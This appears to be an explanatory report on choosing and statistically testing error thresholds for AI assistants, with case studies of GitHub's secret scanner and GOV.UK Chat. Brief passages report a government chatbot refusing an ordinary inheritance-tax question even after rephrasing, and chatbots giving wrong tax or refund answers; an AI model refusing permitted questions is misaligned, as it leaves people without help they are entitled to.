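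In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed their own radiology department in Copenhagen after a new AI tool misread the knee X-ray of its first patient. On average, the 44 staff surveyed would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans but only 6.8% from AI. In earlier research on the same task, human readers had disagreed with experts 10–14% of the time, and the tool had been wrong 13% of the time. Neither the tool nor those readers would have met the limit that staff set for AI.

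Most women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, thought human mistakes were understandable but expected healthcare technology to work without errors. Two gave a reason that matters for setting thresholds: one radiologist's bad day affects a few patients, whereas a fault in an AI system can affect every patient the system screens.

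The largest of these surveys did not find a general double standard. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, interviewed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of loan default, reoffending, suitability for a job and healthy behaviour. People expected algorithms to be wrong about 20–30% of the time but would accept only 5–7%. Their answers about human experts were not consistently different. The surveys may disagree partly because people set stricter limits for a machine when they can compare it with a human. The Danish staff set limits for humans and AI one after the other, and the Swedish questionnaire gave the nurse's results, but the Germans judged only algorithms or only experts for three of the four predictions.

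People also seem to care less about who decides when they have to weigh that against something else. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked combinations of features. The error rate and a second check mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI decided. *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, from Brookings, describes an experiment in which 61% of participants chose an algorithm when it cost less or offered more, compared with 43% when it was equal to a human. More participants chose the human as the stakes rose.

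Tolerance varies with the setting, too. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, analysed answers from 170 members of an online panel. Accuracy was "extremely important" to 24.1% of them for AI tools at work, but to only 8.8% in their personal lives. Respondents didn't give an acceptable error rate, so their answers can't be turned into a threshold. None of these surveys measured how many wrong refunds the shop's customers would accept, but they suggest that an assistant as good as the staff may still draw more complaints.

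### Putting a price on errors

The shop could instead work out how many errors it can afford. Suppose a correct answer saves £4 of staff time and an error costs £20 in follow-up calls and compensation. If the error rate is *e*, the average gain per question in pounds is 4(1 − *e*) − 20*e*, or 4 − 24*e*. The shop breaks even when *e* is 4/24, or about 17%.

Now suppose that one error in twenty costs £2,000, perhaps because the assistant tells a customer that a damaged heater is safe to use. The average cost of an error becomes 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 2,000, or £119, and the break-even rate falls to 4/123, or about 3%.

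| Share of errors that cost £2,000 | Average cost of an error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | £20 | 16.7% |
| 1 in 100 | £39.80 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 20 | £119 | 3.3% |
| 1 in 10 | £218 | 1.8% |

The answer depends heavily on the share of errors that are severe, and the shop has only a rough estimate of that share. If testers have seen 40 errors so far, an estimate of one in twenty is based on only two severe errors.

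The calculation also assumes that staff never make mistakes. If staff would have answered one question in eight wrongly, at a cost of £20 per error, the assistant avoids £2.50 of staff errors per question, and the break-even rate in the simple example rises from 17% to 27%. The shop also has to decide whose costs to count. Wrongly refusing a £60 refund may cost the shop nothing if the customer gives up, so a calculation based only on the shop's accounts could count that error as a saving.

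In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a price on mistakes, delays and declining to answer. They found that on difficult maths questions, models that reason before answering were worth the extra expense once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that a business automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model available, because mistakes are likely to cost far more than running the model.

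At the break-even error rate, the assistant provides no net benefit, so a sensible threshold is stricter. Break-even also applies to each kind of question separately. An assistant with a 10% error rate overall may get 30% of warranty questions wrong, and the shop would do better to send those questions to staff.

### Limits by severity and by group

A single error rate can rank two versions in the wrong order. Suppose version A is wrong 3% of the time, and one in ten of its errors is severe. The shop loses about £2.66 per question with this version. Version B is wrong 10% of the time but never severely, and the shop gains £1.60 per question. A threshold on overall accuracy would favour version A.

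The shop can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. For example, it might allow minor errors in 5% of replies and severe errors in 0.1%. A version exactly at both limits would still gain about 80p per question. Before the test, staff have to define "severe" in terms that two graders would apply the same way, such as a payment to the wrong person or advice that could cause injury. R3 is far too small to check a limit of 0.1%, so the shop would also need tests aimed at severe failures.

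Averages can also hide poor results for some groups of users. If the assistant is right for 95% of requests from fluent English speakers, who make nine requests in ten, and for 65% of requests from everyone else, its overall score is 92%. A minimum score for each group would block that version. The shop has to choose the groups before testing, because anyone who checks enough groups afterwards will find one that scored badly by chance.

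### Safety rules

Safety engineers often use a rule called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It sorts risks into three bands: those nobody may take, those tolerable only if the operator reduces them, and those small enough to leave alone. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explains that in the middle band, developers must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

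ALARP is stricter than comparing costs. Suppose an extra identity check would cost the shop £6,000 a year and prevent £4,000 of wrong payments. The shop would not add the check if it only compared costs, but under ALARP it would probably have to, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. ALARP also makes limits tighter over time, since a safeguard that is too expensive now may become affordable later.

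But ALARP doesn't supply the numbers, so someone still has to decide where the bands begin and what counts as "grossly disproportionate". Teichmann sees the same logic in the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and notes that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

A simpler rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. This avoids arguments about how much risk is acceptable, but it assumes that people have already accepted the present level, which they may not have. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research on self-driving cars in which matching human safety was far from enough for public acceptance. Most people rate themselves as better than the average driver, so hearing that a car beats the average driver doesn't reassure them.

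### The largest acceptable loss

No test can show that two versions are exactly equally good, so a team that wants a new version to be "at least as good" as the current one has to decide how large a drop in performance it would accept. Medical researchers call this the non-inferiority margin. If the current assistant succeeds 94% of the time and the margin is two percentage points, the team needs good evidence that the new version's true success rate is above 92%.

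According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, drug regulators base one margin on preserving part of the existing treatment's benefit, typically at least half, and another on the clinically acceptable difference. They advise using the narrower margin. The shop would need both. If its old search page resolved 70% of requests and the assistant resolves 94%, keeping half the benefit would permit a loss of 12 percentage points.

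The cost method can supply the other margin. In the simple example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 24p per question, so if a cheaper model saves 12p per question, the shop can justify losing at most half a point of accuracy. A wider margin needs less data, and *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that researchers may choose one to avoid the expense of large trials.

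A margin only protects users if the team has to prove that any loss is smaller than the margin. Many teams release a version unless a test detects harm, which makes a poor test easier to pass than a good one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a version is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points, and the test is noisy. Releasing unless the test detects harm lets this version through about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when the team requires proof.

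They also simulated an update that improved results for 31 groups of users but worsened them for one group by slightly more than the margin allowed. The "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a proper non-inferiority test. The loss exceeded the margin by only 0.2 points, so the 99.7% release rate is less alarming than it sounds. Proving that an update is safe can also require more data than is available. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time for this reason.

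Anything that makes two versions look more alike makes the test easier to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. The shop could make the same mistake if it left on a cache that gives both versions the same stored replies.

Setting the margin to zero is rarely practical. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that handle credit cases. A change must significantly reduce the type of error it was meant to fix, and it may break no more than 0.5% of the cases that the old version got right. This limit allows for random variation between runs, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one even when the change is harmless. Counting broken cases is stricter than comparing averages, since a version that fixes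 20 cases and breaks 20 others has the same average as before.

Medical researchers call the build-up of small permitted losses bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of 5 points. Each update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures switched places with each update. Every update was within the margin, but 20 updates would leave both measures 12.5 points lower.

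When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, the software got steadily worse. Comparing each update with every previously approved version controlled this decline. Comparing only with the original version wasn't enough, because once the software had improved, later updates could undo those improvements and still pass. The shop could keep a few old versions and require each new one to stay within the margin of the best of them.

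### One total or several limits?

A team with several measures can combine them into one weighted total or set a limit for each. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) calculated totals from measures including faithfulness, retrieval, cost and speed. With weights that favoured speed, one system that answered questions from scientific abstracts scored 0.801 overall, despite a faithfulness score of 0.445. Another run of the same model had a higher faithfulness score, 0.669, but a lower total, 0.752, largely because it retrieved more text and so cost more. Speed and cost made up about 62% of the total on this task. Maiorano treats compliance with policy, but not faithfulness, as a separate requirement that a good total can't override.

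Spotify uses a separate limit for each metric to decide whether to release product changes. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give the example of a change meant to increase music listening. Minutes of music have to rise, while minutes of podcasts are a guardrail metric, which doesn't have to improve but must not fall by more than a set margin. The researchers say that designing a good score that combines the metrics takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that a complicated one can leave people unsure what their results mean.

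Separate limits can also block too many good versions. If a good version has a 95% chance of passing each of ten guardrails, and the results are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten. To avoid this, the team needs larger tests or fewer guardrails.

A weighted total is still useful for choosing among versions that have met every limit. The cost method is a weighted total with weights in pounds, and it works well for errors that the shop can put right with money.

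### GitHub's secret scanner

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a real product with limits of this kind. GitHub, a service where programmers store code, scans that code for passwords and access keys left in it by accident. Many of the strings it flags are harmless, and developers waste time checking them, so GitHub built a system around a language model to remove these false alarms.

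Suppressing a genuine warning is more serious than raising a false alarm, because it can leave a working key exposed, while a false alarm takes up some of a developer's time. GitHub therefore aimed to reduce false alarms and improve precision (here, the share of alerts that are genuine), but treated recall, the share of real credentials that the system flags, as a safety constraint. A version could advance only if any fall in recall stayed within a predefined range. GitHub also set guardrails for latency, cost, reliability and compatibility with the production system. Among the versions that met all these limits, it chose the one that removed the most false alarms.

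GitHub illustrates the rule with two hypothetical experiments. Experiment A greatly improves precision but breaks the recall limit, so it does not continue. Experiment B improves precision only moderately but stays within the limit, so it continues. A weighted total could easily have favoured A.

The team reran its tests after every meaningful change and changed one major thing at a time, so it could tell whether a new prompt or a new model had caused a difference. It also learned not to trust the labels in its production data. A developer may close an alert because the key was real and has since been replaced, or to get on with other work. If a test counted every closed alert as a false alarm, it would reward the system for hiding alerts about real credentials.

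The final version removed 95% of false alarms on the offline test data while keeping recall within the limit. GitHub treated this as enough evidence to begin online experiments, but not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

GitHub doesn't publish the recall limit, the recall the system achieved or the reasoning behind the limit. Suppose the test data contained 1,000 real credentials. A limit of half a percentage point would let the new system miss five more of them than before, and a limit of five points would let it miss 50 more. The 95% figure would be the same either way, so an outsider can see that GitHub set a limit in advance but can't judge whether it was strict enough.

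## Who agrees the thresholds, and what do law and contracts require?

Suppose the shop's engineers choose the 92% threshold for refunds alone. A week before launch, the head of legal asks why the assistant is allowed to get 8% of refunds wrong, and the engineers can only reply that nobody objected earlier. To avoid this, the shop needs everyone with a stake in the release decision to agree on the threshold before anyone runs the test. Some laws and contracts also require organisations to set thresholds in advance, but the laws mostly let the organisation choose the number.

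### Reaching an agreement

The group should start with the decision that the test will inform, because whether the assistant is good enough depends on what the shop will let it do. Letting it answer warranty queries without staff checking each reply calls for a stricter threshold than letting it draft replies for staff to correct.

One person has to be responsible for the decision. The head of customer service would be a sensible choice, since her team deals with the consequences of bad replies. The product manager who promised a Monday launch would be a poor choice. Legal staff can block a version that would break the law, but they shouldn't have to decide how many clumsy replies customers will put up with.

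People who know the subject then label real replies. Two warranty specialists could independently mark the same 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable and give a reason for each rejection. Experts can also write the questions. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) describes a chatbot for which a team of economists wrote 60 questions, with gold-standard answers and sources. The developers used these to check quickly how changes to prompts and other parts of the system affected the chatbot's answers.

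The disagreements between experts are the most useful part of the exercise. Suppose the two specialists both accept 82 replies, both reject nine, and disagree about the other nine, which are all accurate but incomplete. The assistant scores 91% if incomplete replies are acceptable and 82% if they aren't. Whether it passes a 90% threshold therefore depends on a definition that nobody has written down.

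So the specialists need a rule they would both apply the same way. They might agree that a reply fails if it omits a fact that would change what the customer should do next. A reply that doesn't mention free postage for faulty goods would fail, because a customer might keep a broken kettle to avoid the cost, but one that doesn't name the courier would pass. If five of the nine disputed replies fail under this rule, the score is 86%. The specialists then label a fresh batch to test the rule on replies they didn't have in mind when they wrote it. Where they still disagree, the owner decides and adds the decision to the written criteria.

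The other stakeholders haven't read any of these replies, and they won't learn much from "86%". If the shop gets 20,000 warranty questions a month, that rate means about 2,800 unacceptable replies. It's best to show the group all 14 failures from the sample, since a presenter who picks three could make the assistant look harmless or terrible. The head of customer service may decide that most of them would only cause a second call. The head of legal may notice one in which the assistant says the shop has no responsibility for faults after 30 days, which is wrong under UK consumer law. The group will probably want separate limits for these two kinds of error, which it might not have thought of if it had discussed only the percentage. It also helps if everyone writes down an acceptable number before the discussion, so that people don't just adopt the most senior person's figure.

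The final record contains the threshold statement, the written criteria, the owner of each number, and what happens if a version fails. For example, the head of customer service might own the limit on unacceptable replies, and the head of legal the limit on replies that misstate customers' rights. If a version exceeds either limit, staff keep checking every warranty reply, and the engineers send the failed cases to the owner of that limit within two days. The record should also include any rejected argument for a stricter number, because the objection may turn out to be right.

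### The people who bear the errors

Everyone in that meeting works for the shop. The customers who would get the 2,800 unacceptable replies aren't there.

Their absence is more serious when people can't choose another provider. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, investigates two language model tools that the UK's Home Office uses in every asylum decision, one of which summarises claimants' cases. The campaign group found that officials still don't tell claimants when AI has summarised their case, so claimants are unlikely to know to look for errors and have no obvious way to influence how many the Home Office tolerates. Spot checks of the summaries found higher error rates than the pilot had, and subject experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

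The simplest way to include affected people is to have them label some of the replies that the experts label. Customers may reject a reply that both specialists passed, perhaps because it uses a term that only warranty specialists understand. They can also say which failures would have cost them money and which would only have annoyed them. A dozen customers are too few to estimate what all customers would accept, but they may well point out a kind of harm that staff have missed. The shop would have to include customers who did not complain, since a customer who believed a wrong refusal had no reason to.

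Majority votes can also outvote the people an error hurts most. Gordon and colleagues tried to address this in *Jury Learning* (2022), a study of toxic online comments. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a large pool would label a comment. A developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example by reserving half the seats for members of the group that a comment insults, and the model predicts that jury's verdict. When practitioners chose juries this way, 14% of the verdicts changed. But the jurors' votes are only predictions, and the developer still decides who sits on the jury.

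The organisation also has to consult people before it settles on a threshold. If the shop asks customers to comment on a threshold it has already promised to a supplier, their comments are unlikely to change it.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government has publicly described much of this process for GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the official guidance on the government's website. In late 2023, the Government Digital Service, which runs the site, invited 1,000 people to try an early version. Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. However, the service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that the answers fell short of the "highest level of accuracy demanded" for such a site. The team didn't say what that level was. They also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK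 name, which is a good reason to require more accuracy from this chatbot than from an ordinary one.

The team went on to define six evaluation criteria, which appear in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

- **Groundedness:** responses strictly follow the GOV.UK content that the system retrieved.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** responses address the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
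- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK sources.
- **Factual completeness:** responses include all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

The team aimed for each new version to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on any other. This is a relative threshold with a margin of zero. It can guide development, but it doesn't set how good the chatbot must be before the public can use it.

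Experts did much of the labelling. According to Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, scored the accuracy of answers, and content designers wrote example answers for comparison. The team also used a language model as a grader. In October 2025, DSIT, the government department responsible for GOV.UK Chat, published a transparency record that names the Director of Products and Services as the chatbot's senior responsible owner. According to the record, people also evaluated answers by hand, partly to produce performance estimates for "stakeholder alignment". Officials evidently discussed the scores with stakeholders, but DSIT doesn't describe what they agreed.

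Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that fail address only part of the question. Some of these may be deliberate, because the GOV.UK Chat team designed the chatbot to give a partial answer when it can't find a complete one in the guidance. The failures could therefore include harmless omissions, dangerous ones, and cases where the chatbot worked as intended.

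By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team credits its data scientists and better models. The chatbot ran first on OpenAI's models and then on Anthropic's. The Government Digital Service doesn't say when it measured the 76% or on which questions, so different questions could explain some of the rise. The 2024 pilot, for instance, appeared only on selected business pages.

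The two public pilots were large:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

A sample of 1,338 answers is enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about two percentage points, if the sample is random. The survey of app users is much weaker evidence because it had only 45 responses. The team reports that 73% of these users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%. Both figures are also close to those from 2023, when the answers weren't accurate enough, so user satisfaction looks like a poor substitute for expert review.

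The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies only to questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. To study how long people were willing to wait, the team also had 144 participants try answers at four speeds, and concluded that the average of 10.7 seconds was acceptable to users. It doesn't report a similar study of how many errors they would accept.

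Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) announced the plan to open the chatbot to the public in December 2025, citing the pilots' findings. In February 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how effective the chatbot was at providing accurate information. The minister's reply of 9 March, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), referred to "structured user testing and independent evaluation" but gave no figure. The team published the 90% figure a week later.

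The chatbot was quietly released to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported the same performance as in the recent pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers" and didn't mention the 90% or any other accuracy figure.

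None of these posts and statements gives a score that the chatbot had to reach before launch. Officials may have agreed on one privately, but nobody can tell from the public record whether 90% met a threshold agreed beforehand or whether people saw the result and then decided it was enough. The Government Digital Service defends the figure by calling the scores "in line with industry benchmarks" and higher than those of widely used consumer assistants on government questions. It doesn't name the benchmarks or the assistants, and being better than a general chatbot is a different standard from the one the team cited in 2024.

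### The dispute over 90%

Soon after the chatbot launched, the tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that some of its answers on tax were misleading. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reports that the examples concerned tax-free childcare and capital gains tax. The department said in National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions.

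Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* retells the childcare example. Someone asked whether they would stay eligible if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would, because the scheme had no upper limit affecting them at that level. Parents lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000. An income of exactly £100,000 isn't over the limit, so a grader who checked only the conclusion might accept the reply, but one who checked for important omissions would reject it because another pound of income could end the family's eligibility.

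The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax, ran its own test of the GOV.UK chatbot in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, and a wrong one about giving a house to a sister. The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. It also began with a confident "No" when asked whether somebody with a £33,000 pension had to repay a heating payment, although the answer depends on total income, which the question didn't give. The group's results suggested accuracy below 90%, but its sample was much smaller and covered only tax.

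The consumer organisation Which? also found that an answer about tax on rent left out important information. When its writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot refused to answer, even after she rephrased the question. A stricter accuracy threshold could make such refusals more common unless the team also set a minimum answer rate.

These tests are too small to show that the 90% average is wrong, but they suggest that the argument should be about other numbers. Tax was among the topics with the strongest demand after the quiet release, and an average across all topics could hide a lower score on tax. Public Sector Network similarly points out that the average doesn't show whether the errors fall on trivial questions or on ones that affect somebody's payments, visa or legal obligations. If the team had published a minimum score for each topic and a limit on answers that could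 cost people money, critics could have checked the chatbot against those.

In another defence, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The published evaluations do not score helpline staff on the same questions by the same definition, so they lack the comparison that would make this a strong argument. Public Sector Network adds that a helpline adviser can ask for missing details or pass the caller to a specialist, so a fair test would compare the whole services, not just single answers.

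Users bear most of the cost of an error. The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make them responsible for checking the answers. Which? explains that someone who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice in narrow circumstances, but the chatbot's repeated warnings probably prevent users from relying on this exception. Users therefore have the most to lose from a low threshold, but they had no visible part in setting it.

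### What the law requires

EU law probably wouldn't have required a threshold for GOV.UK Chat either, if it had launched there. The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to set one. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk AI systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score credit or assess eligibility for public benefits, as well as safety components of some regulated products. A chatbot that only explains the rules on benefits probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and neither would the shop's help desk. A tool that assists officials with asylum applications could count, although the Act exempts some systems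 that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". The term most naturally means a required success rate, perhaps with a confidence level, rather than a requirement that every test pass. The provider chooses the rate and must be able to justify it.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare its accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Buyers can then compare the declared figure with their own results. The duty to declare sets no minimum, so a provider that honestly declares 80% has met that duty even if 80% is not appropriate for the system's purpose.

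Providers do not yet have to comply with the EU duties for high-risk systems. These were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

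Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The finished standards could include methods for choosing metrics and reporting uncertainty. They are unlikely to set a single required score, because the same rules have to cover exam grading and credit scoring.

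In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make a manufacturer's own thresholds binding. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device may submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the software, how the company will test each one, and the acceptance criteria it must meet. The FDA, which is under no pressure to meet a launch date, examines the criteria before the tests are run. If it authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time, but it can't use the plan to release a change that fails the criteria. The FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans only makes recommendations, but Congress has given the agency the power to include performance requirements in a plan.

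Other governments rely on guidance. In 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority consulted on a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It covers made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to malicious prompts. Its use is voluntary, and each organisation has to decide what result is good enough for its application. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard for government AI in the same year. Agencies that follow it must define metrics in advance and evaluate a system against them before integrating and deploying it, but the standard doesn't set a required score.

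Regulators sometimes set numerical thresholds, as US rules for rapid flu tests do. If a manufacturer compares its test with a molecular one, the two must agree on at least 80% of positive samples, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 70%. The regulator can be this specific because every such test does the same job and laboratories have an accepted method for finding the right answer. A rule for "help-desk assistants" would have to cover thousands of different jobs, many of which have no agreed set of right answers.

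### Writing the threshold into a contract

A buyer can make a threshold binding through a contract without waiting for a law. Acceptance tests have long been part of software procurement. Under the UK government's Model Services Contract, the parties sort faults into five levels of severity and can use a test plan to cap the number of less serious faults. The buyer issues a certificate when the supplier passes, and payment can depend on that certificate.

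If the shop buys its assistant from a supplier, it can attach the R3 threshold statement to the contract. The two companies then have to decide who keeps the test cases, who pays for the specialists, how many attempts the supplier gets, and whether a failure means a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract. An assistant that passes in March may run on a different model by June, so the shop should also require a new test before the supplier changes the model or the prompt.

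The contract should also separate errors by cause. The Government Digital Service told other departments that its chatbot can only be as good as the content they publish. If the shop's returns page is out of date and the assistant repeats it faithfully, the supplier will reasonably refuse to pay for the mistake. The shop could hold the supplier to a threshold for faithfulness and make its own staff responsible for keeping the pages correct. The shop would still need to test factual accuracy, because customers don't care which company caused the error.

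Neither a contract with the supplier nor a good average score limits what the shop owes its customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal held that he had no reason to think one part of the website was less reliable than another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A company that had set a sensible threshold and met it would have better evidence of such care, though it might still have to compensate a customer for a wrong answer.

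## How many test cases show that a threshold is met?

Suppose the shop sets a threshold of 90% for warranty questions and tests the assistant on 100 of them, drawn at random. The assistant gets 93 right, and the grader makes no mistakes. This doesn't establish that the assistant meets the threshold, because the threshold applies to all the warranty questions customers might ask, and a test of 100 gives only an estimate of the success rate on those. An assistant that would answer 88% of all such questions correctly would get 93 or more out of 100 about one time in 13.

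### The range around a score

For a score *p* on *n* cases, the two ends of the Wilson confidence interval, a standard choice for success rates, are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. A score of 93 out of 100 gives an interval from about 86% to 97%, so the true rate could well be below 90%.

Many people use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works well with thousands of cases. It is unreliable with small test sets and high scores, which are common at a release gate. If the assistant gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for any failures, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that the simple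 formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases.

They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from an assumption about which true rates are likely and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, 93 correct answers out of 100 give a probability of about 80% that the true rate is above 90%. Some managers may find this probability easier to use than an interval.

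The Wilson formula also lets a team work out the required score before the test. The lower end is above a threshold *t* exactly when the score is above *t* + 1.96√(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*). For a threshold of 90%, this gives:

| Test cases | Correct answers needed | Chance that a version truly at 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 96 | 44% |
| 200 | 189 | 70% |
| 400 | 372 | 97% |

With 100 cases, the gate would block a version that is truly five points above the threshold more often than not.

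The number of cases needed therefore depends on how far above the threshold the team expects the version to be. R3 has 400 requests and a threshold of 92%, and the assistant needs 379 correct to show that it meets the threshold. A version with a true accuracy of 96% would pass about 92% of the time, but one at 94% would pass only about 30% of the time. The shop would need about 1,340 requests to give the 94% version an 80% chance of passing.

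Some guides start from the desired precision instead. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) uses *n* = *z*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*ε*², where *m* is the expected score and *ε* the margin of error. An expected score of 80% with a margin of five points requires about 246 cases, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The formula is fine for reporting a score, but it doesn't give the probability that a good version will pass.

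### When there are no failures

For severe errors, the shop hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 300 cases and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. So if 300 cases produce no failures, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* cases with no failures is roughly 3/*n*.

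By this rule, the shop needs about 3,000 cases without a severe error to support a limit of 0.1%. If there is one severe error, it needs about 4,700 cases in total. A version with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail most of the time, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a severe error. To pass 95% of the time, a version would need a true rate of about one severe error in 60,000 cases.

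A perfect score on a small safety test is weak evidence. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business agents, requires agents to pass every case on safety and authority rules in every repeated run. This is a sensible rule for blocking a release, but if the test has 50 such cases, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

### Guilty until proven innocent?

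A statistical test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the results contradict it. The shop can assume that a version is below the threshold until the results show that it is good enough, or assume that it is good enough until the results show otherwise. A third option is to ignore uncertainty and compare the score with the threshold. With 100 cases and a threshold of 90%, these rules lead to very different decisions:

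| Rule | Correct answers needed | Releases a version truly at 85% | Blocks a version truly at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume good until shown to be bad | 85 | 57% | Almost never |
| Compare the score with 90% | 90 | 10% | 1% |
| Assume bad until shown to be good | 96 | Under 0.1% | 56% |

All three rules use the same 100 cases, and the lenient and strict rules also use the same 95% confidence level. The strict rule prevents false passes but causes many false blocks, and the lenient rule does the opposite.

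A smaller test also affects the lenient and strict rules differently. With only 20 cases, the 85% version passes the lenient rule about 83% of the time, so a team can improve its chances by testing less. Under the strict rule, even 20 correct answers out of 20 are not enough, which gives the team a reason to collect more cases. This is the main argument for the strict rule when errors are serious. The lenient rule may be reasonable when a false block does more harm, for example if the version in use is paying refunds to the wrong people and the new one fixes that.

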